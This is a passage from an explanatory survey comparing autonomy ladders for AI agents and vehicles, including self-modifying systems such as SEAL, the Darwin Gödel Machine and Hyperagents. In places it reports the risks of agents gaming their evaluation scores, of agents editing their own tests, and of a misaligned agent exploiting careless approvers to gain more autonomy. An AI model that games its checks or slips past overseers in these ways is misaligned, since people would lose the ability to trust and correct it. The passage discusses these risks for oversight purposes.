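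To draw a useful distinction, the definition has to require that the learning procedure itself change, because in a loose sense almost all learning is recursive. Each night's training changes what a recommender shows the next day, which changes what people click on and so what it learns the next night. But this changes only the data that go into the procedure.

Recursion is also separate from how deep a change goes. If an AI agent rewrites a cache's discard routine every week without changing itself, the cache system changes its own code, but the way it makes those changes stays the same. A model that changes only its parameters might still change how it learns, if those parameters determine what it trains on.

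### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this second kind. In its method, SEAL, a language model writes "self-edits", which contain material for its own training and sometimes settings such as the learning rate.

One experiment tested whether a model could remember a passage well enough to answer questions about it without seeing it again. The model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, first wrote a list of implications of the passage. Software then trained a copy of the model on the passage and the list, and tested the copy on questions that came with the passage.

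An outer loop taught the model to write more useful lists. In each round, the model wrote five lists for each of 50 passages. The software trained and tested a separate copy of the model for each list, then trained the model to write lists like the one that had helped most. Each trial took 30 to 45 seconds, so the 250 trials in a round would take two or three hours if run one after another. After two rounds, the model's own lists worked slightly better than those from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

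| Training before the questions | Correct, one passage at a time | Correct, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's lists, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's lists | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's lists, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The second experiment used visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark and a smaller model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Given a few solved examples of each puzzle, the model chose from a menu of ways to make more, such as rotating or flipping them, and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. After the outer loop had trained it to make these choices, 72.5% of its attempts solved the puzzle, compared with 20% before. With a human-designed configuration, the success rate was 100%.

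The puzzle result is weaker evidence than it looks because Zweiger and colleagues tested only eight puzzles, which they had selected as ones the model could solve with the right training. The 72.5% success rate is 29 out of 40 attempts, five per puzzle.

SEAL is recursive in a limited way. The outer loop changes the model's parameters, which changes how the model writes its next self-edit. But people designed both loops, and the training method doesn't change. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. Both studies restrict self-edits to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

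Zweiger and colleagues also gave the model a series of passages and let it update itself after each one. Its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. A system can therefore change itself repeatedly without improving overall.

### An agent that edits its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for improvements. This "Gödel machine" makes a change only after proving that the change will help. The idea has remained theoretical because such proofs are rarely available for practical programs.

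*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to work on software. The agent edits its own code to produce a new version, which attempts a set of programming tasks. Versions that still work go into an archive. In each round, the system picks agents from the archive to modify themselves, so a weak version can still be the ancestor of a strong one.

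*Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the code around it, such as better tools for editing files.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* argues that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, since improving itself is a coding task. This is plausible, but a higher benchmark score is only indirect evidence that the agent now writes better modifications to its own code. Zhang and colleagues add that the argument holds only when the task resembles self-modification. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

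People also fixed more of the process than the name suggests. A procedure that the agent can't edit analyzes its past results and selects what it should improve. The agent also can't change how the archive works or how the system picks the next parents. *Recursivism* (2026), an essay on art that changes itself, describes the system as rewriting part of its own evolutionary mechanism, but that mechanism is fixed in the original description.

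The system would probably be weak S2 on Tan's scale. It rewrites programs, but for a set number of rounds and not because it has detected a need.

### An editable improvement procedure

*Hyperagents* removes one of these restrictions. Zhang and colleagues combined a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which edits the program that contains them both, including its own code. The meta agent has access to earlier versions and their scores, and chooses what to change.

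The system ran five times, for 100 rounds each, on two tasks outside ordinary coding. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot as it learns to move. The robot had to walk forward in training and raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The table gives median scores on the final tests.

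| System | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent fixed | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| No archive of earlier versions | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to each task | 0.59 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the gain came from learning to use that format. The difference between the full system and the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant, but the full system reached about the same scores without anyone adapting it.

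Some of its changes affected how it improved itself. One version wrote a program to track scores across generations. Another kept notes on failures, including a change that was meant to correct a harsh reviewer but produced one that accepted 94% of papers.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such changes helped the system improve in general by moving evolved agents to the new task of grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They kept each meta agent fixed for 50 rounds so that any gain would reflect what it had already learned about making improvements.

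| What they carried over from the earlier tasks | Median gain in score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| The task agent | 0.10 |
| The meta agent | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This is the most direct evidence in any of these experiments that a system's changes to itself affected how well it made later changes. But the starting agent again failed because of the answer format, so part of the meta agent's advantage may come from having learned to fix this. The advantage also shrank with time, and earlier experience seems to have given little or no lasting benefit. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without reached 0.61, which was not a significant difference.

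Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement, whereas *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls its system "fully open-ended". That description is hard to reconcile with the parts of the system that people kept fixed.

Other successors change how the search works. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by the success of all of an agent's descendants. It also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while working on a problem. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that earlier agents usually based each edit on one failed attempt at one task. Its agents can also compare their attempts at several tasks or study how an agent from another lineage handled the same task.

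### Who decides what counts as better

| System | What it could change | What people fixed | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Its parameters, and through them how it writes training data and chooses settings | Both training loops, the training method and the menu of tools | Correct answers to supplied questions and puzzles |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language model, the instructions on what to improve, the archive and the choice of parents | Scores on coding benchmarks |
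| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including its improvement procedure | The language model, the tasks, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents | Scores on tasks with known answers or a simulated robot |

People chose the measure of success in every case, partly because an experimenter needs a fixed measure to tell whether a system has improved. If the paper-review agent could choose its own measure, it could get a perfect score by counting every prediction as correct.

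Even with a fixed measure, agents could find ways to raise their training scores without getting better at the job. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this risk remains in their system, although they kept the final test tasks away from the agents. They also ran the agents in isolated environments, limited their computing resources and recorded every change.

Even so, they suggest that future systems might edit their own evaluation process, and they have already made preliminary attempts to let agents improve the choice of parents. Tan argues that nobody would then be checking the evaluation process. An AI system that redesigned its own tests would have to show a person that the new tests still protect what the old ones protected, which would limit it to redesigns that a person can follow.

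## Ladders that rank by what the human still does

Human-role ladders, such as Sheridan and Verplank's, rank a machine by what someone still has to do while it runs. Property-based ladders leave out the person who has to check a system's changes. The levels of driving automation, which many people know from news about self-driving cars, are another human-role ladder.

### Who drives the car

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the current form of a standard that this engineering association first issued in 2014. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary report, it began as a shared technical vocabulary and later expanded to recognize the roles of people. It has six levels:

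| Level | Name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drives with the help of one feature, such as cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Watches the road while the car steers and controls its speed |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Can stop watching, but must be ready to take over |
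| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing, as long as the car stays within the conditions its makers designed it for |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing, under any conditions |

SAE International calls features at levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems" and those at levels 3 to 5 "automated driving systems".

A level applies to the feature in use, not to the car. The same car might use a level 3 feature in slow motorway traffic and a level 1 feature on a country road. The level depends on the role the design gives the driver, not on what the driver actually does. Someone who reads messages while a level 1 feature controls the speed still has the role of driver, but is neglecting it.

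Automatic emergency braking has no level, although it works without the driver's approval. The levels cover only features that do some of the driving on a sustained basis, and emergency braking acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role.

In the best-known ladder based on the human's role, the steps between levels don't all change the same thing. Moving from level 1 to level 2 adds to what the car controls, moving to level 3 changes who watches the road, and moving to level 4 changes who deals with a failure. Moving to level 5 changes only where and when the car can drive. The human's role stays the same, since a passenger in a level 4 taxi does as little as one in a level 5 car would.

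SAE does not call any of these cars autonomous. An SAE speaker told SAE Update (2022), the association's magazine, that the standard had discouraged the word "right from day one". CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that popular language, state laws and the industry all use it differently, so readers would learn little from it. SAE also prefers to call a task automated, because "autonomous vehicle" does not make clear whether the car merely has a feature or is using it.

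ANSI (2018), the body that coordinates standards in the United States, gives another reason to avoid the word "autonomous". Even a highly independent car will depend on communication and cooperation with outside entities, so the word implies too much self-sufficiency. On Simmler and Frischknecht's ladder, by contrast, a learning car that exchanges warnings with whatever vehicles are nearby ranks at the top, because it counts as open. By SAE's reasoning, the same car isn't autonomous if it needs those warnings to drive.

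### Beyond full automation

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which write standards together, do use the word. ISO/IEC (2022) published standard 22989 to fix the terminology of AI. It has six levels of automation, which Gipiškis and colleagues summarize in their catalog of risks, and places autonomy above them:

| Level | What it means |
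|---|---|
| No automation | The operator fully controls the system |
| Assistance | The system assists the operator |
| Partial automation | Some sub-functions run by themselves, but someone outside the system controls it |
| Conditional automation | The system does sustained, specific work while someone stands ready to take over |
| High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without outside intervention |
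| Full automation | The system performs its entire mission without outside intervention |
| Autonomy | The system can change its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention, control or oversight |

The levels up to full automation describe how much outside intervention the system still needs. A fully automated system needs none, so the next level has to use another criterion. A robot that delivers parcels around a town all day without any help is fully automated, but it would be autonomous only if it could decide to work in another town or to sweep the streets instead.

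The six lower levels describe an arrangement between a machine and the people around it, while the top level describes an ability of the machine and so is closer to self-reconfiguration on a property-based ladder. Two engineers could therefore agree on how much help the delivery robot needs and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

ISO/IEC also defines heteronomy, the opposite of autonomy, as operating under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight. Read literally, the two definitions leave a gap. If the company stopped monitoring its delivery robot but the robot still couldn't change its goal, the robot would be neither heteronomous nor autonomous. The company's choice of goal might itself count as control, which would make the robot heteronomous. On that reading, a machine whose goal was chosen by people is autonomous only if it can change that goal.

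ISO/IEC's definition is stricter than most. Other definitions explicitly include a goal that people set in advance, according to a glossary from bidt, a Bavarian research institute. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an unmanned system's autonomy as its ability to achieve goals that a human operator or another system has assigned. The delivery robot could be highly autonomous by the NIST definition but not autonomous at all by ISO/IEC's.

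Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US research center, has a ladder that draws on both SAE's and ISO/IEC's. Its levels run from "manual" to "machine only". The manual level, at the bottom, mixes criteria because it covers scripts with a deterministic outcome that the operator fully knows and controls. A script with a random element wouldn't fit there, even if someone controlled it closely.

Gipiškis and colleagues avoid this mixing by treating supervision and autonomy separately. They use ISO/IEC's six levels of automation for the degree of supervision, and their own version of Simmler and Frischknecht's ladder for autonomy as a capability. They note that the supervisor could be a human, a weaker but more reliable AI system, or a program that follows fixed rules.

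### Five roles for an agent's user

The driving levels assume one task and one driver. An AI agent can do many kinds of office work, and its user can take part in more ways than keeping control or giving it up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) therefore names each level after the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent.

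Their running example is an agent that can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate a computer's windows and menus. The user asks it to help them understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same at every level.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
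| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarizes reports on request and completes lines of code | Controls the whole workflow |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads and summarizes reports while the user analyzes the data | Can take over the agent's work at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks which areas of the literature to explore and whether its references are reliable | Can pause it, comment and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
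| L4 | Approver | The agent chooses its own sources and data. It asks only for things like passwords and for approval of important steps | Can approve, refuse or supply what is missing |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report with figures | Can read its activity log or press an emergency off-switch |

Level 3 (L3) and Level 4 (L4) agents would both ask the user for a password at a login screen. Before writing the report, an L3 agent might also ask the user to describe what it should contain, while an L4 agent proposes a casual document with bullet points and asks for a yes or no. If the user says no, the L4 agent offers other formats.

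Feng and colleagues use the example, in which the model never changes, to argue that autonomy is a design decision. Developers often treat it instead as something that grows by itself as models improve. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a much weaker one can have a lot if its task is simple.

They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs unchecked in the background all day. An agent that has dozens of tools but stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy than the first.

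The argument is convincing about the role that a developer offers the user. As Feng and colleagues accept, whether that role works depends partly on the agent's capability. If a developer removes every control except the off-switch from an agent that gets lost after three web pages, the agent is L5 by design, but the user will soon have to do the research themselves.

A user may also fail to play the role the design assigns. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may lose interest and approve whatever they are shown, and that a misaligned agent, whose aims conflict with its user's, could exploit this to gain more autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some people misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. These users are much like SAE's inattentive driver.

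### Certificates for a maximum level

If developers choose an agent's level, other people need a way to find out what it is. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular set of tools in a particular environment.

The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body might be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. It would run its own tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it, though a minor change might need only a quick review.

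Certificates could also help engineers choose a better mix of agents. A group of only L1 agents would do nothing, because each would wait for an operator. A group of L5 agents might rarely communicate, which would make it hard to steer or debug.

Feng and colleagues give an example that also shows the limits of certificates. Suppose a safety test measures whether an agent can earn money by itself. An L5 agent succeeds, and an L4 agent fails because it stops to ask for approval. If any user can give that approval with a click, the two agents are about equally risky, even though their certificates would show different levels. A certificate shows that a person has a say, but not whether the person has the time, knowledge or motive to refuse.

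### Counting the tasks

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the driving levels differently. Their levels depend on how many tasks an agent can perform and how closely its "principal" (the person or system directing it) must oversee it.

| Level | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Act only as the principal dictates | |
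| A.1, restricted | Perform one task automatically, with direct oversight of the rest | |
| A.2, partial | Perform a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| A.3, intermediate | Perform most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | AlphaGo; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| A.4, high | Perform all tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Waymo's self-driving car |
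| A.5, full | Perform all tasks without oversight | |

A system's level depends on which tasks the assessor counts. AlphaGo chooses all its own moves in the board game Go, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it at A.3 because people start and end its games, deal with technical problems and make sure it follows tournament rules. If choosing moves were the only task counted, it would be at A.5. Similarly, Feng and colleagues' calculator agent could be at A.5 if the assessor counts only the agent's own tasks, all of which it performs, or at A.1 if the assessor counts an accountant's tasks, of which it performs only one.

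Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add separate scales for efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality, because they don't expect this scale to describe an agent completely. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at A.3, but AlphaGo is much lower on efficacy and generality because it can affect only a game and handles only one kind of task. Someone who looked only at autonomy might give the two systems the same safeguards.

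They also disagree with ISO/IEC about where self-chosen goals belong. They put an agent that generates its own goals "in an unbounded way" at the top of their scale for goal complexity, not autonomy, so an agent could reach A.5 while pursuing a single goal that somebody else chose. This seems clearer, because doing a job unaided is different from choosing which job to do.

Feng and colleagues believe the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider A.5 undesirable unless the agent's effects are fully contained, its abilities are limited and it is robustly aligned with what people want.

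### Counting the steps without a person

In *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos try to formalize autonomy levels based on the human's role. They divide time into steps and write u(t) for what the user sends to the system at step t. Empty brackets, ⟨⟩, mean the user sends nothing.

| Level | Condition | In words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, non-autonomous | u(t) ≠ ⟨⟩ for every t | The user sends input at every step | A robot under remote control |
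| A1, intermittent | After every t there is a later step with input and a later step without | Input never stops for good, and neither do the gaps | A robot vacuum cleaner that sometimes gets stuck |
| A2, eventual | For some t, u(t') = ⟨⟩ for every t' > t | Input stops for good at some point | A vacuum cleaner that learns to avoid getting stuck |
| A3, full | u(t) = ⟨⟩ for every t | The user never sends input | A vacuum cleaner in a simple room that its makers fully anticipated |

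These levels apply to single functions, not whole products. A car may drive itself while its passenger still picks the music, so its driving and its music player can be at different levels. Kugele and colleagues say that a product with many functions is autonomous if all its functions are, and not autonomous if none are. They see no precise way to classify a product when only some of its functions are autonomous.

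The definitions leave out at least one kind of machine. Suppose a robot works alone on its first day and then needs input at every step forever. It isn't at A0, because it worked alone on the first day, and it isn't at A1, because there are no more gaps between inputs. It isn't at A2 or A3 either, because the input never stops.

Level A1 is also very broad. It includes a system that needs input every second minute and one that needs it every millionth minute, or about once in two years. Kugele and colleagues distinguish them by the share of steps without input during a limited period:

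α = (number of steps without user input) / (total number of steps)

A system that receives input at every second step has α = 0.5, and one that receives input at every millionth step has α = 0.999999. The closer α is to 1, the more autonomous the system.

The ratio α depends on how long a step is. Suppose a machine needs one command an hour. If a step lasts a second, α is 3,599/3,600, or about 0.9997. If it lasts a minute, α is 59/60, or about 0.98, and if it lasts an hour, α is zero. The ratios of two machines are comparable only if the assessor uses the same step length for both.

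Kugele and colleagues acknowledge that α ignores what the messages contain, and suggest that information theory might help. Suppose someone flies a drone for ten minutes by choosing left, right or straight ahead every second. If the three are equally likely, each choice carries about 1.58 bits of information, or about 951 bits for the flight. Choosing one of 1,024 equally likely destinations takes only 10 bits. The difference matches the common view that a drone given only a destination is more independent than one steered every second. But a commander's approval of a missile launch carries at most one bit, so information isn't a good measure of how much a decision matters.

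Counting messages also misses silent supervision. Suppose a driver watches the road for an hour with a level 2 feature on and never needs to touch the controls. For that hour α is 1, the same as for a passenger asleep in a level 4 taxi. Kugele and colleagues place SAE's level 2 at A1 and level 4 at A3, but a record of the user's input during that hour wouldn't show the difference.

### The alarm clock at the top

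Kugele and colleagues admit that very simple machines can reach the highest levels of their ladder. An alarm clock, once set, works without interaction or learning, so it "technically" falls under A2 or A3.

The clock needs no further input once it is set, which meets the condition for A2. But Kugele and colleagues allow a fully autonomous system to receive its goal at the start, so the clock is at A3 if setting the alarm counts as giving it a goal. The vacuum cleaner that sometimes gets stuck is only at A1, even though it finds its way around furniture while the clock only keeps time.

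The clock reaches the top because the conditions mention only the user's input. A machine may need no input because it can handle whatever happens, or because hardly anything that happens can affect its task. To tell these two cases apart, an assessor has to look at how difficult the task is and how much the surroundings vary.

Kugele and colleagues say that autonomy is harder to reach in a broad or unpredictable setting, and that higher levels usually require learning. But neither the setting nor learning is among their four conditions, so the clock qualifies. They correctly describe such machines as less complex and sophisticated than others at the same levels, but this means that the level has to be supplemented with a second description. Antsaklis's formula, which multiplies the goals a system can achieve by the uncertainties it can cope with, would give the clock a low score.

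### What an agent can do and what it may do

A company that uses agents has to decide how much to let each one do by itself. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how the oil company ExxonMobil approaches this decision. They find Feng and colleagues' roles clear and widely applicable, but say the roles come with no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or what might happen if it goes wrong. Their own framework therefore has two ladders, one for capability and one for permission.

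| | What the agent can do (C) | What it may do (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognize patterns or give simple results when called | Perform a single task when a person calls it ("hands on") |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people | Recommend, while people do everything else ("instructions on") |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that people define | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse each step or other protection against harm ("eyes on") |
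| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Work toward a goal within fixed limits, while people handle exceptions ("mind on") |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitor it and adapt | Act within policies that people set in advance ("mind off") |

Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest level they may allow. They then ask whether the risk at a given level is acceptable, considering what could go wrong, whether anyone could undo it and who would be accountable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application before anyone uses it.

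One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan the whole job, which puts it at C4, but the company allows it only A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. A person watches the results and approves important steps. The company considers A3 reasonable because staff can check the output against reliable records and reverse the repairs.

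The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3, but the company allows it only A2, so it only gives advice. Its conclusions are hard to check, and equipment of the wrong size is hard to replace once it is down a well.

Capability, like openness, depends on where an assessor draws the system's boundary. Each agent in the data-repair system is at C3 by itself, but the whole system reaches C4 because a supervising agent combines their work into a longer plan.

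The claim that capability should always cap permission is less convincing. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a narrow scope, but their table limits a C1 system to A1, where it acts only when a person calls it. A thermostat is hardly more capable than C1, yet it has to act without being called to be useful.

### User roles in a risk score

The Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) includes human-role levels as one part of a broader assessment. Whoever fills it in chooses one of Feng and colleagues' five roles. L1 and L2 count as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium, and L5 as high.

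The same person also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as the sensitivity of its data and whether anyone can reverse its actions. A single 3, or an autonomy level of L5, puts the agent in the high-risk tier whatever its average score. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that many harmless features couldn't hide one dangerous one. They illustrate it with scores for typical agents, including these six:

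| Type of agent | User-role level | Average score | Highest score | Risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent, such as one that resolves customer complaints | L5 | 2.33 | 3 | High |
| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | L5 | 1.92 | 3 | High |
| Agent that uses outside tools | L3 | 2.08 | 3 | High |
| Agent that makes purchases or payments | L3 | 1.25 | 2 | Medium |
| Decision support, such as advice to physicians | L1–L2 | 1.42 | 3 | High |
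| Assistant that searches internal documents | L1–L2 | 1.17 | 2 | Medium |

The decision-support system is in the high-risk tier because it may handle medical or financial records, even though a person makes every decision. The payment agent is only in the medium tier, although it acts with much less involvement from its user. These scores are illustrative, not measured, but they show why a user's role is a poor substitute for a risk assessment, since approving every recommendation does not stop the system from leaking the records it uses.

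In these examples the special rule for L5 makes no difference, because both L5 agents already score a 3 on several dimensions. An agent scores a 3 on autonomy, one of the twelve dimensions, if it operates without real-time oversight, so almost any L5 agent should have at least one 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different people may score the same agent differently.

### What an overseer learns from each kind of level

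Suppose the museum's assistant writes letters and sends them once an employee has approved them. It varies its wording, keeps no notes and has no web access. Its user is an approver, which is L4, and it is at level 3 on Simmler and Frischknecht's ladder. The museum and its supplier could then change it in two ways:

| Version of the assistant | User-role level | Property-based level |
|---|---|---|
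| Original | L4 | 3 |
| The museum removes approval and every other control except the off-switch | L5 | 3 |
| The supplier retrains the original every night on staff corrections | L4 | 4 |

The user-role level helps the museum's manager plan staffing. At L4, someone with the authority to refuse a letter must be available, and the approval button must work. If an offensive letter reaches a donor at L4, the manager knows an employee had the chance to stop it, whereas at L5 the donor may be the first person to read it.

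The property-based level is more useful for deciding how long to trust a test result. If the assistant handled 500 sample letters well in June, that result is still good evidence in July as long as nobody has changed the assistant, but not if it has trained every night since. The level based on the user's role doesn't show this difference, because it is L4 before and after the training starts.

The machine's properties can also affect how well a person performs the role. An employee can check a letter for wrong dates and rude wording without knowing how the assistant wrote it. A bank clerk who must approve a loan program's decisions has a harder job if the program is opaque. The clerk can read the application and disagree with the result, but can't tell whether the result reflects something important that the clerk missed or an error in the program.

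## How a system is given its level in practice

The museum's assistant is easy to place on either kind of ladder because its description includes all the information needed. An assessor of a real system has to find that information, and what the score means depends on the evidence used. Code shows what developers allow a system to do, observation shows what it did on one occasion, and tests show what it can do.

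### Reading the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score an agent without running it. This is cheaper than a live test, and an agent that never runs can't do any damage. They read the orchestration code, which is the software that passes text between a language model, its tools and its user. Their scheme covers programs built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents, and has five attributes:

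| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that stops the agent from changing its host computer directly | Access to both the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Developers fix how the agents interact | Flexible, with a limit on the number of exchanges | No limit |
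| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Most scores depend on a setting that a rater can search for. AutoGen's setting for human input, for example, has the values "always", "terminate" and "never", which match the three levels in the fourth row. The result is five separate scores, none of which concerns learning, and no overall level. Cihon and colleagues cite Simmler and Frischknecht's taxonomy but take only its automation levels.

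Three researchers scored ten applications by consensus. Eight could run any code, seven had unrestricted environments and seven never consulted the user. All ten kept logs or displayed their activity. Letta and Langflow scored "higher" on every attribute except observability. GraphRAG, which reasons about data, scored "lower" on three attributes and "middle" on the other two.

A single setting can mislead when a program contains several agents, because one may talk to the user while others work without consulting anyone. Cihon and colleagues describe GraphRAG and another application, Dream Team, this way. Their scoring rules put such mixtures at the middle level, but they rated GraphRAG "lower" and Dream Team "higher".

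Reading the settings correctly doesn't settle every comparison. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suspect the answer depends on which actions need approval, which the code flag doesn't record.

### Whether raters agree

Cihon and colleagues also tested how well the three researchers' scores matched. They used Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

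κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of pairs of ratings that agree, and P_e is the share that would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The overall value was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial, but it varied by attribute:

| Attribute | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Orchestration | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
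| Observability | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0.30 |

They explain the low value for actions by noting that developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, which makes the code harder to review. For observability, raters had trouble distinguishing logs that help developers from information that a user could follow.

The kappa for actions may also be lower because eight of the ten applications were at one level and two at another. Raters who guessed in those proportions would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If the individual ratings had roughly the same proportions as the consensus, a kappa of 0.30 means that about 78% of pairs agreed. The same calculation gives about 80% for orchestration, where the scores were more spread out, so the raters may have agreed almost as often about actions.

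The test was small, with ten applications and three raters, but no comparable test seems to exist for the other schemes in this section or for Simmler and Frischknecht's ladder. Without one, nobody knows how much a published level depends on who scored the system.

### Watching from outside

In *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, Pittman (2024) points out that existing measures rely on details an outside observer doesn't have, such as a system's goals and mission. Someone who sees an unfamiliar drone overhead, for example, doesn't know its mission and can't read its code. Pittman proposes comparing what the machine does with a table of what a person would do.

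The table breaks each action into parts. A left turn, for example, consists of a speed, a duration and an angle:

T_l = {T_v, T_d, T_a}

The level then comes from comparing two sequences of actions:

L ≡ ε(Σ H_a, Σ O_a)

H_a stands for the human actions in the table and O_a for the observed ones, and the sums collect them over the observation period. The function ε is an edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. Pittman converts this score to a five-level scale based on the driving levels. Scores below 2 give level 1, scores from 2.0 to 2.9 give level 2, and so on up to 5.9. The result is a minimum level, since an observer can't infer the most a machine could do.

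Suppose a human driver would turn left and then right, and each difference from that sequence adds 1 to a car's score. A car that makes the same two turns scores 0 and is at level 1. A car that gets lost and makes three extra turns scores 3 and is at level 3.

The measure therefore gives a higher score to any difference from human behavior, including mistakes. This might help distinguish a computer-controlled aircraft from one with a remote pilot, but a self-driving car that had learned to imitate good drivers would be at the bottom of the scale. Pittman's algorithm also ignores any action that isn't in the table, so it would miss actions that only a machine would take. Bertschinger and colleagues' information-theoretic measure doesn't compare the system with people, but it needs a record of the system's internal state.

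Pittman presents the measure as a theoretical framework, and the algorithm as an illustration of its logic, not a practical program.

### Results without regard to means

Antsaklis's formula bases a system's level on its performance, multiplying the goals it can achieve by the uncertainties it can cope with. In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020), Antsaklis stresses that the definition leaves out how the system achieves its goals, so a rule-based controller and an opaque neural network have the same autonomy if they achieve the same goals under the same conditions. Learning raises a system's level only if it helps the system cope with more uncertainty, whereas on Simmler and Frischknecht's ladder learning raises the level by itself.

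Uncertainties are hard to list, so Antsaklis offers an alternative based on how much outside help the system needs:

L = M_G / M_I

M_G measures the goals, as before, and M_I measures the interventions needed to achieve them. The example is a home thermostat whose goal is to keep the residents comfortable while using little energy. A simple thermostat achieves this only if the residents change the setting whenever they go out, come home or go to bed. A smart one uses sensors to detect whether anyone is home, so it needs fewer interventions and has more autonomy.

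The two formulas are equivalent only if M_I is the inverse of M_U, the measure of uncertainties. Antsaklis assumes this, then shows what happens without it by scoring the driving levels in two ways, with M_G fixed at 10:

| Driving level | M_I as the inverse of uncertainty | Autonomy | M_I in roughly equal steps | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
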